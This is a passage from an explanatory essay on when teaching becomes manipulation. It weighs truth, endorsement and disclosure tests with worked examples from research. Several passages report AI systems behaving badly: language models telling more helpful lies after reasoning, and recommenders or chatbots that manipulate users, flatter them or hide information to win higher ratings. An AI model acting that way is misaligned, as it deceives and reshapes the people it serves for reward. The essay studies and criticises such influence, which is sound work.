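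The table compares three versions of the test, assuming that the biology teacher in the last row believes what he teaches. Hanna's objective standard gives the same result as the first column when the belief itself is faulty.

| | Is the belief true? | Does the teacher think so? | Does the available evidence settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant relies on an outdated rule | No | Yes | No |
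| A teacher in 1880 presents Newton's laws as exact | No | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant lies, but the limit has just changed | Yes | No | Yes |
| A teacher in 1860 presents natural selection as settled | Yes | Yes | No |

No two columns match in every row. The first is the natural one for deciding whether a learner needs correcting, and the second for deciding whether to blame a teacher. The third is the most useful for setting a curriculum, because a school has to decide what to teach before anyone knows which of its current beliefs will turn out to be false.

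### When the best available belief is false

All three versions have trouble with a teacher who knowingly teaches a false belief for good reason. Physics teachers, for example, teach Newton's laws knowing that they are not exact. At motorway speed, Newton's formula for momentum is wrong by about five parts in a thousand trillion, which no pupil will notice. At half the speed of light, it gives an answer 13% too low.

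The reason for teaching a false belief is clearest when the learner cannot yet consider the truth. Suppose the truth is the curve y = x², for x between 0 and 1, and the learner can consider only straight lines. The line with the smallest average squared error is y = x − 1/6, which is never wrong by more than 1/6 in that range. A teacher can lead the learner to it by showing the two points where the line crosses the curve, at x = 0.21 and x = 0.79. Both points are accurate, and although the belief they lead to is false, it is as close to the truth, by that measure, as the learner can get.

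A defender of the truth test can reply that the teacher should call the line an approximation. "Newton's laws are accurate at everyday speeds" is true, and a sixteen-year-old can understand it. Inon's pupils who learned that a triangle's angles add up to 180 degrees were probably thinking only of flat triangles, and if so, their belief was true. This reply deals with many simplifications taught in school, but it works less well for a learner who drops the qualification or is too young to follow it. The limits of the approximation matter because at x = 3 the straight line gives 2.83, while the correct answer is 9.

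So how much truth is it worth giving up to help someone decide well? Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility*, treat this as a trade-off that can be measured. In the game they devised, a guide knows what each colour and pattern of mushroom is worth. A tourist, who knows nothing, has to pick one of three mushrooms, and the guide may tell her the value of one feature. Liu, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?*, use the same game and score each message like this:

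score = w · usefulness + (1 − w) · truthfulness

Truthfulness is +1 for a true message and −1 for a false one. Usefulness is the average value of the mushroom the tourist will pick after hearing the message. The weight w runs from 0, for a guide who cares only about truth, to 1, for a guide who cares only about the tourist's choice. The guide is more likely to send a message with a higher score.

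For example, suppose red is worth 0, blue −2, spots +1, a plain cap 0 and stripes −1. The patch has a red spotted mushroom (worth 1), a red plain one (0) and a blue striped one (−3). The tourist assumes any feature she hasn't heard about is worth 0, and she picks each mushroom with a probability proportional to e³ᵛ, where v is the value she expects it to have.

If the guide truthfully says that spots are worth +1, she picks the best mushroom 91% of the time and gets 0.77 on average. If he exaggerates and says +2, she picks it more than 99% of the time and gets 0.99. The lie gains only 0.21 in usefulness and loses 2 in truthfulness, so it scores higher than the truth only if w is above about 0.90.

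A true statement can also do harm in this game. If the only spotted mushroom in a patch is blue, it is worth −1. The statement that spots are worth +1 is still true, but it steers the tourist towards a mushroom she should avoid.

In their first experiment, Sumers and colleagues found that people playing the guide aimed to be both truthful and useful. The second experiment put these goals in conflict. Participants used a slider to show whether they would send a message or stay silent, and they made graded trade-offs between the two goals. Liu and colleagues report that, without special instructions, people were more willing to send a false message the more useful it was. Asking them to concentrate on honesty or on helpfulness shifted their choices toward that goal.

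Liu and colleagues then had seven language models of the time play the guide. Asking a model to reason in writing before it answered clearly raised the estimated w in four of them. In the chat version of Llama 2, it rose from 0.68 to 0.90. Most of the models told more lies when they reasoned first, and far more of the lies were helpful, so thinking about what the listener needs does not by itself make a speaker more truthful.

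The number of the listener's choices that the speaker considers does seem to matter. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, simulated an earlier version of the game, with nine objects and 84 possible sets of three. The table gives the results for speakers who always send a message that best serves their aim. The last column shows how well the listener would do on average across all 84 sets after hearing the message.

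| The speaker aims for | True messages | Value of the choice at hand | Average value over all choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| accurate beliefs | 100% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| a good choice now | 49% | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| good choices among all nine objects | 100% | – | 1.28 |

The speaker who considers only the choice at hand says something false about half the time, and the listener does much worse when she applies the message to other choices. The speaker who considers all nine objects never needs to say anything false, and he helps the listener more than the speaker who cares only about accuracy. That speaker picks a true message at random, so he often tells her something she cannot use.

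This result comes from one small world with one message per speaker, and it is less clear-cut when speakers choose less precisely. The far-sighted speaker is then truthful only 53% of the time, compared with 36% for the short-sighted one. A different speaker, who tries to get the listener to take the single best object, is truthful only half the time even when he considers all nine and chooses perfectly. He has no reason to prefer a true message to a false one that leads to the same object.

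Still, the simulations suggest that a useful falsehood can reasonably be judged by how widely the learner will apply it. Newton's laws are accurate enough for every calculation most pupils will ever make. An exaggeration that helps someone make one decision may mislead her in the next, and a teacher who expects this has put the first decision ahead of the later ones.

### False evidence for a true belief

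The truth test also covers evidence, and sometimes a teacher can reach a true belief most cheaply by means of false evidence. Zhu and colleagues give an example that uses *ridge regression*, a standard method for fitting a line to data. The learner wants to find the slope θ in y = θx. Because data are often noisy, she distrusts steep slopes and chooses the θ that minimises

(θx − y)² + λθ²

The first term measures how badly the line misses the example, and the second penalises steepness. The learner's estimate of the slope is θ̂ = xy / (x² + λ). Suppose the true slope is 2, the teacher shows one example at x = 1, and λ = 1, so that θ̂ = y/2. An honest teacher reports the true value, y = 2, and the learner concludes that the slope is 1. If the teacher falsely reports y = 4, the learner correctly concludes that the slope is 2.

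Zhu and colleagues call a teacher honest if it must give the correct label, and lying if it may give any label. They say that lying may raise ethical questions in education. In general, the false label is θ*x + λθ*/x, and the second term is the lie. It grows with the learner's bias against steep slopes (λ) and with the true slope (θ*), and it shrinks as x increases. In this example, the lie is 2 at x = 1 and would be 0.2 at x = 10.

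The teacher could also use correctly labeled examples. Nine at x = 1 would bring the learner's estimate to 1.8, and either ninety-nine at x = 1 or a single one at x = 10 would bring it to 1.98. Such examples can bring her estimate as close to the true value as the teacher wants, but never exactly to it. The false label saves the teacher effort.

The learner's estimate also stays correct if she later sees n honest examples at x = 1, since it is then (4 + 2n)/(n + 2), which equals 2 for every n. The false label cancels her bias however many such examples follow, so this is about as good a case for false evidence as one could construct.

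But this depends on the teacher being right about the learner. If she doesn't discount, so that λ = 0, the honest example leaves her at exactly 2 and the false one leaves her at 4. Zhu and colleagues note that when the teacher does not know λ, no finite set of examples is sure to teach the slope exactly. He has to quiz her to find out how much bias to correct for.

The same thing can happen between people. Suppose a doctor knows that a patient halves every health warning she hears, so he doubles the figure he gives her for the risk of smoking. She ends up with the right estimate of the risk but a false belief about what the research found. If she repeats the doctor's figure to a friend who takes warnings at face value, the friend will believe that the risk is twice what it really is.

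Here the two halves of the truth test conflict. If a true conclusion excuses false evidence, a detective may plant a gun on a man who did commit the murder. The jury would reach the correct verdict, but hardly anyone would say that he had informed them. If false evidence is never acceptable, the teacher must leave the learner with a slope of 1, or use many more examples, to avoid giving her a false number that only offsets her bias.

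Noggle's theory does not clearly settle this, because the doctor is moving the patient's belief about her own risk towards the ideal and her belief about the figures away from it. The stricter rule seems better for people, mainly because they remember evidence, reuse it and pass it on. A program that computes one slope and discards the data does none of these things, so the objection to lying to it is much weaker.

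### Genuine examples that are not typical

A teacher can also give a distorted impression without using false labels, by showing genuine examples that are not typical. This is a well-known way to mislead, but it can also help the learner. Zhu and colleagues describe a learner who estimates a bell curve from the average and spread of the examples. In one dimension, a teacher can convey the curve exactly with two examples.

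Suppose the average height in some population is 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. If the teacher introduces two people who are 162.9 cm and 177.1 cm tall, the learner will calculate the correct average and standard deviation. With two people chosen at random, her estimate of the standard deviation would be within 10% of the true value only about one time in ten. She wrongly assumes the two were chosen at random, but her conclusion is right because the teacher allowed for that assumption when choosing them.

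Selection can help even more when the learner has a poor memory. Suppose two equally common kinds of rock contain an average of 4% and 6% of a certain mineral. The amounts in each kind follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best possible rule is to divide them at 5%, which is right 84% of the time. Now suppose a student classifies a new rock by recalling one random example of each kind and choosing the kind whose example is closer in mineral content.

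If she trained on random samples, she will be right about 75% of the time, because she sometimes recalls an atypical one. If the teacher showed her only rocks with exactly 4% or 6%, whatever she recalls gives the right dividing line, and she gets the full 84%. The gain depends on her forgetting, because a student who remembered and used every sample could learn the same line from a large random collection.

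However, the student who saw only tidy examples has no way of knowing that the two kinds overlap. She may expect to be right every time, but she will be wrong on about one rock in six. The student who trained on random samples is worse at sorting but has seen some awkward cases. The tidy lesson therefore passes the truth test for the first student's belief about where the line is, but may fail it for her belief about how far to trust that line.

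The teacher can correct this by saying that real rocks vary more than the samples, or by showing harder-to-classify ones later. Starting with clear cases is still often sensible. Zhu and colleagues report that one family of learning algorithms has much better guarantees of reaching the answer quickly if examples far from the boundary come first.

### True beliefs planted by bad means

The truth test works well on liars who want someone to believe something false. A salesman who knows that the furnace is expensive and persuades a buyer that it is cheap fails every version of the test, even though both results he showed were genuine. The belief is false, he knows it, and the evidence as a whole contradicts it.

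Truth is a much less useful criterion when the belief being encouraged is true. Noggle describes a dinner at which two people compete for the affection of a third. One is a chemist who tends to talk at length about his work, which annoys the person they both want to impress. The other mentions a new finding in chemistry, knowing it will start him talking. The finding is real and bears on the chemist's research, and he may even be grateful to hear about it. Noggle still counts this as manipulation, because the rival means to distract the chemist from what matters at the dinner. That judgment requires a standard of relevance as well as one of truth.

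Hand also needs a separate rule about method. As Tillson explains, Hand allows teachers to persuade students only by rational means, either by presenting the relevant evidence with sound arguments or by relying on an authority that the students recognise. Without this rule, a teacher could hypnotise a class into believing that smoking causes cancer and still satisfy the epistemic criterion.

In *Indoctrination, Moral Instruction, and Nonrational Beliefs*, Merry argues against judging indoctrination by content alone. He separates beliefs that contradict the evidence, such as that people can walk through solid objects, from beliefs that nobody can test, such as reincarnation. The first kind fails the truth test, but the test can't be applied to the second. Merry thinks a person can reasonably hold an untestable belief if she can reflect on her reasons and listen to objections.

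Merry gives the example of a child who asks what happens when you die. A parent might answer that we face judgment, that we are reborn, or that we cease to exist. Merry does not approve of telling children what one knows to be false. But he thinks any of these answers would become indoctrination if the parent hoped to make the belief unshakable, whether or not the answer is true.

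## Whether the learner would endorse the process

A teacher who hypnotises a class into believing that smoking causes cancer gives them a true belief, but the students would probably still object if they found out. The endorsement test uses that reaction to distinguish manipulation from teaching.

This test is based on the view that a belief is someone's own if she can look at how she came by it and accept that history. That is more plausible than requiring her to have worked it out alone, since people get most of their beliefs from others. Someone who learned chemistry from a strict teacher can describe exactly how she was taught without losing any confidence in chemistry. But someone who discovers that a rival invented the rumours behind his dislike of a colleague will probably feel that the dislike was never really his.

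The test also explains why the same technique can be acceptable for one person and wrong for another. A smoker who pays a hypnotist to help her quit has no reason to object, but the class does. Unlike the truth test, this test also applies to beliefs nobody can check, such as beliefs about what happens after death.

### Four kinds of approval

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why the timing of the learner's approval matters. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. Suppose the assistant has learned that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It soothes her, and she ends up eating badly and feeling content about it.

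If consent beforehand counts, the assistant should follow the rule Alice made at the start. If approval at the time counts, it should do whatever she welcomes at each moment. If approval in hindsight counts, the process is acceptable because Alice ends up content. Approval under full information depends on what Alice would think if she knew what the diet was doing to her and why the assistant had been so reassuring. No one can just ask her for this last kind of approval, because she may never be fully informed.

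Consent beforehand is the version closest to medical and legal practice, but people can consent to an influence only as it is described to them. They therefore can't consent to one that is hidden from them, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*. Influence can also differ from its description without anyone intending it. Casement (1983), in *Another Look At Indoctrination*, imagines a teacher who presents three views of stealing and wants the students to decide for themselves. His own view shows through, and some students adopt it because they are in awe of him, though they may have agreed only to a balanced discussion. Casement calls this indoctrination because of its effect on the students.

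In *Ethics and Education* (1966), the philosopher R. S. Peters argued that some ways of passing on beliefs are not education because they lack "wittingness and voluntariness". Roughly, the learner must know what is going on during the lesson and take part willingly, and a hypnotised class does neither.

This requirement is weaker than approval. A pupil can know that he is being drilled in irregular verbs, go along with it and still think it a waste of time. Peters may have had good reason to require no more. *Richard Peters and his legacy* (White and White, 2022) explains that he saw education as initiation into worthwhile activities by people already adept in them. Someone not yet initiated is badly placed to judge whether the activity is worthwhile, but she can usually tell that she is being taught. Even so, a strict reading of "voluntariness" would exclude much compulsory schooling, and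 young children can hardly consent at all.

### Williams's test

Williams (2002), in *Truth and Truthfulness*, proposes a test that compulsory schooling can pass. He considers societies where the powerful teach the weak that the social order is just. Williams thinks the weak's acceptance of this belief does not make the order legitimate if the power of those who benefit produced the belief.

However, he does not think power discredits every belief it helps to produce. Pupils often start school under some kind of coercion, and a good teacher replaces it with other powers of persuasion. "Much successful education, after all, is a benign form of seduction," he writes. His test is therefore whether people would give up a belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. A pupil who attended geography lessons only because the law made her, and learned there that Lima is in Peru, has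 no reason to give up that belief.

Williams saw that whether people would endorse the process depends on what else they believe when they consider it. If they keep all their current beliefs, they would endorse almost any process. If they judge by an outsider's beliefs instead, the test adds nothing to the outsider's criticism. He proposes starting with their current beliefs and imagining them questioning those beliefs step by step.

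Suppose members of a less powerful group believe that their society is just. They realise that they believe this only because members of the more powerful group, whom Williams calls the instructors, trained them to. They then see that the instructors' authority comes from the system, so the instructors are in a position to vouch for it only if it really is just. They also notice that the instructors benefit from the system, which would explain why they taught this even if it were false, so the teaching no longer gives them a reason to believe it.

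Learners can ask the same questions about geography and still accept what they were taught. Teachers have no obvious motive for teaching that Lima is in Peru unless it is at least likely to be true, and the lessons suggest other ways to find out. But people must be able to start this questioning. Williams notes that the subjects in *Brave New World* may never ask whether their society is just, because their rulers have suppressed the habit of reflection. He condemns the subjects' treatment directly, as an abuse of power.

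Williams's test is also about whether the belief survives, which is not quite the same as whether the learner approves of the process. If the hypnotised class learned what the teacher had done, they could look up the evidence on smoking and keep the belief, but still be furious with the teacher.

### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues devised a formal model for comparing the different kinds of approval. It extends the *Markov decision process*, or MDP, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. An MDP has a set of states S, a set of actions A, a rule T giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function R that scores each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total score over a horizon of H steps.

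In an ordinary MDP, the reward function never changes. A *Dynamic Reward MDP*, or DR-MDP, adds a set Θ of *cognitive states*. Each cognitive state θ includes whatever affects how a person evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The rule T now gives the probability of the next cognitive state as well as the next external state, so the agent's actions can change the person. Each θ also has its own reward function R_θ, so one person may score the same event differently at different times.

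The total score therefore depends on which θ evaluates each step:

U = Σ R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1

Here sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action taken. The formula is incomplete until someone specifies θ, which means deciding whose endorsement counts.

In the main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing. Showing him the content makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, while doing nothing returns him to his original state. The table gives his score for each action.

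| | System shows conspiracy content | System does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before the influence | −100 | +10 |
| Bob after the influence | +100 | −100 |

Over ten steps, the original Bob would give +100 to a system that never showed him the content and −1,000 to one that always did. The influenced Bob would give the first system −1,000 and the second +1,000. No policy is best according to both, and Carroll and colleagues call such a case *normatively ambiguous*.

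Suppose Bob scores each step by how he feels at the time. If the system always shows him the content, he scores the first step at −100, before it has influenced him, and every later step at +100. The total over H steps is −100 + 100(H − 1), compared with 10H if the system does nothing. Over two steps, influencing him earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. Under this scoring, the system should therefore influence Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

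A stronger initial objection only delays this. If the original Bob scored the first step at −10,000, influencing him would still give a higher total score over 113 steps or more. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible cognitive states who cannot return to the first. Over a long enough horizon, maximising approval at the time always favours the influence if the best average score per step is higher after it than without it.

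Even if the original Bob hates the idea so much that he gives it a worse score the longer the horizon is, the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two would keep adjusting their scores forever. Adding their scores also assumes that a unit of approval means the same for both of them, which philosophers and economists dispute.

The obvious alternative is to score every step by Bob's initial preferences. If he starts out uninfluenced, the system leaves him alone, which seems right. But if he was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracy content. If he later stops believing the theories, it will convert him back, because his initial preferences favor that. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him in the influenced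 state, he will ask to stay there.

A therapy chatbot would have the same problem if it learned what a client wanted while he still approved of his unhealthy thought patterns. It would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Requiring consent beforehand protects people from unwanted change, but it also lets their first opinions permanently override later ones.

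### Eight answers to whose endorsement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system that can change the people it serves. Each can be read as an answer to whose endorsement counts.

| Objective | Who evaluates each step | Best policy for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step | Show the content (if H > 2) |
| Final reward | Bob as he is at the end | Show the content |
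| Initial reward | Bob as he was at the start | Preserve whichever state he started in |
| Natural shifts reward | Bob as he would have been at that step without the system | Do nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Bob as he is at that step, but the system may not alter how he would have developed | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Bob as he is now, with the system looking only one step ahead | Preserve whichever state he is in now |
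| Privileged reward | One version of Bob, chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version of Bob, each with a veto | Do nothing |

Maximizing real-time reward fails because it leads to converting Bob. Final reward corresponds to approval in hindsight, and it is even more permissive because the original Bob's objections don't count. Even with one step, converting him earns 100 from the converted Bob, while leaving him alone earns 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate an answer after reading it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering users or hiding information, and users may rate a conversation highly even though it distorted their beliefs.

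Besides lock-in, initial reward has the problem that following someone's original wishes can mean turning them into a person who rejects those wishes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. If his AI assistant pushes him into poetry, he will come to dislike the life, valuing it at −10 per step. Under initial reward, the assistant should still push him into poetry and keep him there, because the ambitious Derek would have wanted it.

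Under final reward, the best policy keeps Derek writing poetry until the last step and then stops, so that he has his ambition again when he looks back and approves of the years he hated.

Natural shifts reward accounts for the ways people would change anyway, but not for the system helping someone think better than he would have on his own. It also leads the system to push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without interference. Constrained real-time reward avoids this by forbidding the system to change how the person develops, which leaves the system with nothing to do in most of the paper's examples. A tutor under the same rule could not teach a pupil anything that would change how she evaluates things.

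Myopic reward removes any incentive to change Bob to gain later approval, but some harmful influence is rewarded immediately. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender can offer news or clickbait. Users prefer the clickbait at first but then lose trust in the recommendations. A system that maximizes only immediate reward chooses the clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid this.

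Approval under full information fits most naturally as a privileged reward. The designer could choose to consult the person as she would be if, in Eliezer Yudkowsky's formulation, she knew more and thought faster. But it is hard to find out what that person would say. Roderick Firth's version of such an ideal observer has to be omniscient, and no designer can consult an omniscient observer. Carroll and colleagues also suggest that a designer could score each step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. This might well protect Bob, but someone would have to decide which beliefs are correct, which is what the truth test was meant to settle.

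Williams raises a related objection to Jürgen Habermas's proposal that a sound belief is one people could accept in a discussion free from illegitimate power. Williams sees no general way to say in advance which kinds of power are illegitimate, since argument is a kind of power too. Any description of the ideal discussion therefore contains a view about which influences are acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, avoids choosing between the different versions of a person. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* (UD) if the person would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing from every cognitive state they could reach. Among those policies, the system picks one that cannot be improved for any version of the person without making it worse for another. This rules out converting Bob, because the original Bob rates the content below doing nothing. But one version's objection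 is enough to block a change that every other version would welcome, so the system may be left doing nothing.

Requiring unanimity can also permit an unpleasant influence. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two, a situation he scores at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant can get him to drink two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Every version of Charlie prefers two units to one, and frightening him is optimal under ParetoUD. Yet the anxious Charlie scores his new situation at −5. His case resembles that of the patient whose doctor exaggerated the risk of smoking, except that Charlie also has to live with the worry.

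Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their examples show that no version of the test is safe in every case, even when everyone's evaluations are known exactly. Because the examples are small and invented, they don't show how often such failures would happen.

### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues use the same states, actions and scores as in the Bob example to tell a story that casts doubt on its apparent lesson, that we should trust the person's original evaluation. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised and feels energetic, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. She then wants the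 trainer to nudge her even on days when she is tired and won't want it.

Many people will think the trainer should nudge Diana and the video system should leave Bob alone. Perhaps the energetic Diana represents her better, whereas Bob the conspiracy theorist seems a product of illegitimate influence. But the model doesn't specify which changes are legitimate, so any rule based only on the model's structure must treat Bob and Diana alike. If people's judgments about the two cases are right, such a rule is wrong about one of them.

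A boy who hates mathematics might score each lesson at −100, then love the subject after the first lesson and score every further one at +100. He would then be horrified by the thought that his teacher might have left him alone. We would usually praise the teacher, although the boy's evaluations changed exactly as Bob's did.

One could respond that the model leaves out what matters, such as whether the videos were true or whether the boy can now solve equations. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information and express it as rewards. Anyone who responds this way also concedes that approval alone is not enough, because if we need to know whether the videos were true before deciding which Bob to believe, we are relying partly on the truth test.

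### When influence produces its own approval

The most serious objection to the endorsement test is that successful brainwashing makes its victims approve of it. After ten steps of conspiracy content, Bob would rate those steps at +1,000. Someone who can change what people believe may also be able to change what they think about being influenced, so more thorough manipulation passes the test more easily.

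Giving the learner more information may not solve this. Suppose someone proves to Bob that the algorithm chose the videos only to keep him watching. He may reply that he was lucky the algorithm led him to the truth. A scientist might say the same about the chance conversation that got her interested in physics. Both understand how they came to their beliefs, but Bob judges that history by standards he may have acquired from the videos.

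Williams's questions can sometimes help more, because they direct attention to the source's reasons for spreading the belief. Bob could notice that the system would have shown him the videos whether or not they were true, and that he trusts their makers mainly because the videos told him not to trust anyone else. That should weaken his confidence. But if he has also learned to treat every doubt as the work of the conspirators, he may never question the videos in this way.

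One reply to the objection is to require that an uninfluenced version of the learner endorse the process. The original Bob objects to the videos, and they cannot have shaped his judgment. In the formal model, this means using the judgment of either the initial Bob or the Bob who would have existed without the system.

The uninfluenced learner may know much less than the later one. A boy who has never understood any mathematics is poorly placed to decide whether learning it would be good for him. If we always side with the uninfluenced learner, we give up one of the main benefits of teaching, which can improve the standards by which people judge things. Carroll and colleagues (2023) raise a similar objection to treating any significant change from a person's initial state as harm, since a good news service also changes its readers' beliefs.

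The meaning of "uninfluenced" is also unclear. Without the videos, Bob would still have been influenced by friends, newspapers and advertisements. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare a system's effects with those of doing nothing, but a recommender has to put something on the screen, so it has no obvious way to do nothing. In their clickbait example, they treat news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Schools have the same problem, because a child who is not in class still learns from someone.

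Another reply is to ask whether the learner endorses the method rather than the result. Bob likes the beliefs the videos led him to, so he should judge the method without knowing what beliefs it will produce. Would he want a system to show his daughter whatever kept her watching, if it might just as easily convert her to a view he despises? If not, he approved only of the conclusion. The boy who loves mathematics would probably pass this test, since he would be happy for a good teacher to explain other subjects to his friends in the same way.

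This version is harder for a manipulator to satisfy, but whether learners would endorse a method depends on how we describe it. "Showing people examples" describes what both the consumer adviser and the furnace salesman do, and nearly everyone would endorse it. "Showing people examples that lead them to the truth" makes their approval depend on the result again. To find a useful description between these, we have to decide which features of a method matter, and we can't decide that by asking what the learner would approve.

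Influence can also change people's views of teaching methods. A cult may teach its members that isolation from their families is a good way to learn, and they may sincerely recommend it to everyone, including members of rival cults. Carroll, Foote and colleagues' model cannot directly represent a person's view about how their own evaluations should change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest extending it so that each reward function also scores changes from one cognitive state to another. But those scores would also depend on θ, so an influencer could try to change them too.

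Someone who shapes a learner's beliefs can also shape her approval of the process, so her disapproval may be better evidence than her approval. Suppose that, once they know the details of how they were influenced, 98% of well-taught people and 95% of brainwashed people approve. Learning that someone approves then multiplies the odds that she was well taught by only about 1.03, while learning that she disapproves multiplies the odds that she was brainwashed by 2.5. Disapproval is evidence of brainwashing only if well-taught people disapprove less often than brainwashed people do. If only 80% of the well taught approved, as might be true of fourteen-year-olds, disapproval would instead be evidence of good teaching.

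## Whether the influence would survive being disclosed

A learner's approval is weak evidence if the influence itself may have produced it. Another test is to tell her what the teacher is doing and see whether she still ends up with the belief. A geometry proof works just as well on someone who knows that the teacher wants to convince her, but a planted rumour usually does not.

This test comes from philosophers who define manipulation as hidden influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two early versions of this definition. In 1981 the political theorist Alan Ware described manipulation as influence whose target does not know or understand how it is affecting her. In 2005 Alan Strudler made the stronger claim that manipulation works only because the target is unaware of what the manipulator is doing.

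Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give the best-known version of this criterion in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. Influence is covert if the person is not conscious of it and could not easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting them. In their view, a nutrition label is not manipulative, but a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level may be manipulating its customers, because it relies on an effect that people don't notice.

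Susser and colleagues argue that hidden influence does some harm even when it benefits the person. They compare people influenced by a well-meaning manipulator to a man who finds one day that a bad habit he has struggled with all his life has gone. The man would be glad, but he might also be confused and suspicious, because he could not explain his own behaviour.

### From a definition to a procedure

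An influence can be hidden without depending on being hidden. The geologist's students may have no idea how she chose the rocks, but they would probably learn just as much if she explained. Strudler's condition concerns this dependence, which an experiment can measure. Suppose a learner's confidence in the target belief is b₀ before the lesson, b₁ after a lesson with no explanation, and b₂ after the same lesson with an accurate account of what the teacher is doing. Then

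dependence on concealment = (b₁ − b₂) / (b₁ − b₀)

This measure is the share of the influence that disclosure removes. It is 1 if disclosure cancels the influence, 0 if disclosure makes no difference, and negative if disclosure strengthens it. Williams's test also concerns whether a learner would keep a belief once she understood its origins, but this measure is numerical and does not require her to reflect on her whole upbringing.

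The disclosure has to be fairly complete. Susser and colleagues point out that just telling people that someone is manipulating them does not neutralise the effect. They also need to know who is doing it, how, and why.

### Influence that works by being recognised

Some influences work only if the learner knows what the teacher intends. Grice (1957) makes this point in *Meaning*, in asking what it is for a person to mean something. Suppose a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that a detective will suspect its owner. He has not told the detective anything, and his plan will fail if the detective realises what he intends.

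Grice then compares a photograph with a drawing. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with another man, it will make him suspicious whether or not he recognises that this was the point of showing it. He would be just as suspicious if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the same scene, however, will convince him only if he thinks the artist meant to inform him and was not just doodling.

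Grice concludes that to mean something is, roughly, to intend to produce an effect by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The recognition must also give the audience a reason, not merely cause the effect. If a man blushed uncontrollably whenever he recognised a certain kind of grunt, Grice would not say the grunt meant anything.

Disclosure ruins the handkerchief plot, makes little difference to the photograph, and is necessary for the drawing to work. Much teaching resembles the drawing, since a pupil who sees her teacher point at a rock assumes the teacher had a reason for choosing it.

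Lying also resembles the drawing, because someone who draws a scene that never happened still needs Mr X to recognise that he is supposed to believe it. The liar hides the fact that he would have made the same drawing whatever the truth was. An adequate disclosure must therefore include what the teacher would have shown if the target belief had been false.

### A worked example

Suppose a tenant wants to know which pets her lease allows, and she considers two possibilities equally likely. Under concept A the lease allows only dogs (x), and under concept B it allows dogs and cats (y). Someone who has read the lease gives her dogs as one example of a permitted pet.

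A naive learner assumes that the speaker picked a permitted pet at random. The chance of hearing "dogs" is then 1 under A and 1/2 under B. By Bayes' rule, her confidence in A becomes

(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 2/3

Now suppose she learns that the speaker is a helpful adviser who follows the rule of Bayesian pedagogy with α = 1, choosing each example in proportion to how confident it would make a naive learner in the truth. If A is true, the adviser can only say "dogs", since cats are not allowed. If B is true, "dogs" would leave a naive learner 1/3 confident in B, while "cats" would make her certain of it. The adviser therefore says "dogs" with probability (1/3) / (1/3 + 1) = 1/4. The tenant's confidence in A rises to

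1 / (1 + 1/4) = 4/5

She reasons that an adviser who could have mentioned cats probably would have.

Finally, suppose she learns that the speaker is an advocate for A, a landlord who dislikes cats and would have said "dogs" under either lease. The chance of hearing "dogs" is 1 in both cases, so her confidence in A is 1 / (1 + 1) = 1/2, where it started.

| What the tenant knows about the speaker | Chance of "dogs" under A | Chance of "dogs" under B | Confidence in A | Dependence on concealment |
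|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (she assumes a random example) | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | – |
| He is a helpful adviser | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 | −80% |
| He is an advocate for A | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 100% |

Disclosure strengthens the helpful adviser's influence but cancels the landlord's, even though both gave the same example and it was true under either lease. If the lease allows only dogs, the landlord leads the naive tenant towards the truth, so the truth test would not identify him as a manipulator.

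The disclosed figures are also accurate. Over many such leases, half of each kind, A is true in 80% of the cases where a helpful adviser says "dogs", but in only 50% of the cases where the landlord says it. The naive tenant trusts the adviser too little and the landlord too much.

The size of the gain depends on how selective the adviser is. At α = 2 the tenant's confidence would rise to 10/11, and at α = 0, where the adviser chooses at random, it would stay at 2/3. The 4/5 figure also assumes the adviser expects a naive listener. If he expects her to reason about his choice, and she knows this, her confidence rises to 6/7, and further rounds of this reasoning bring it ever closer to 1.

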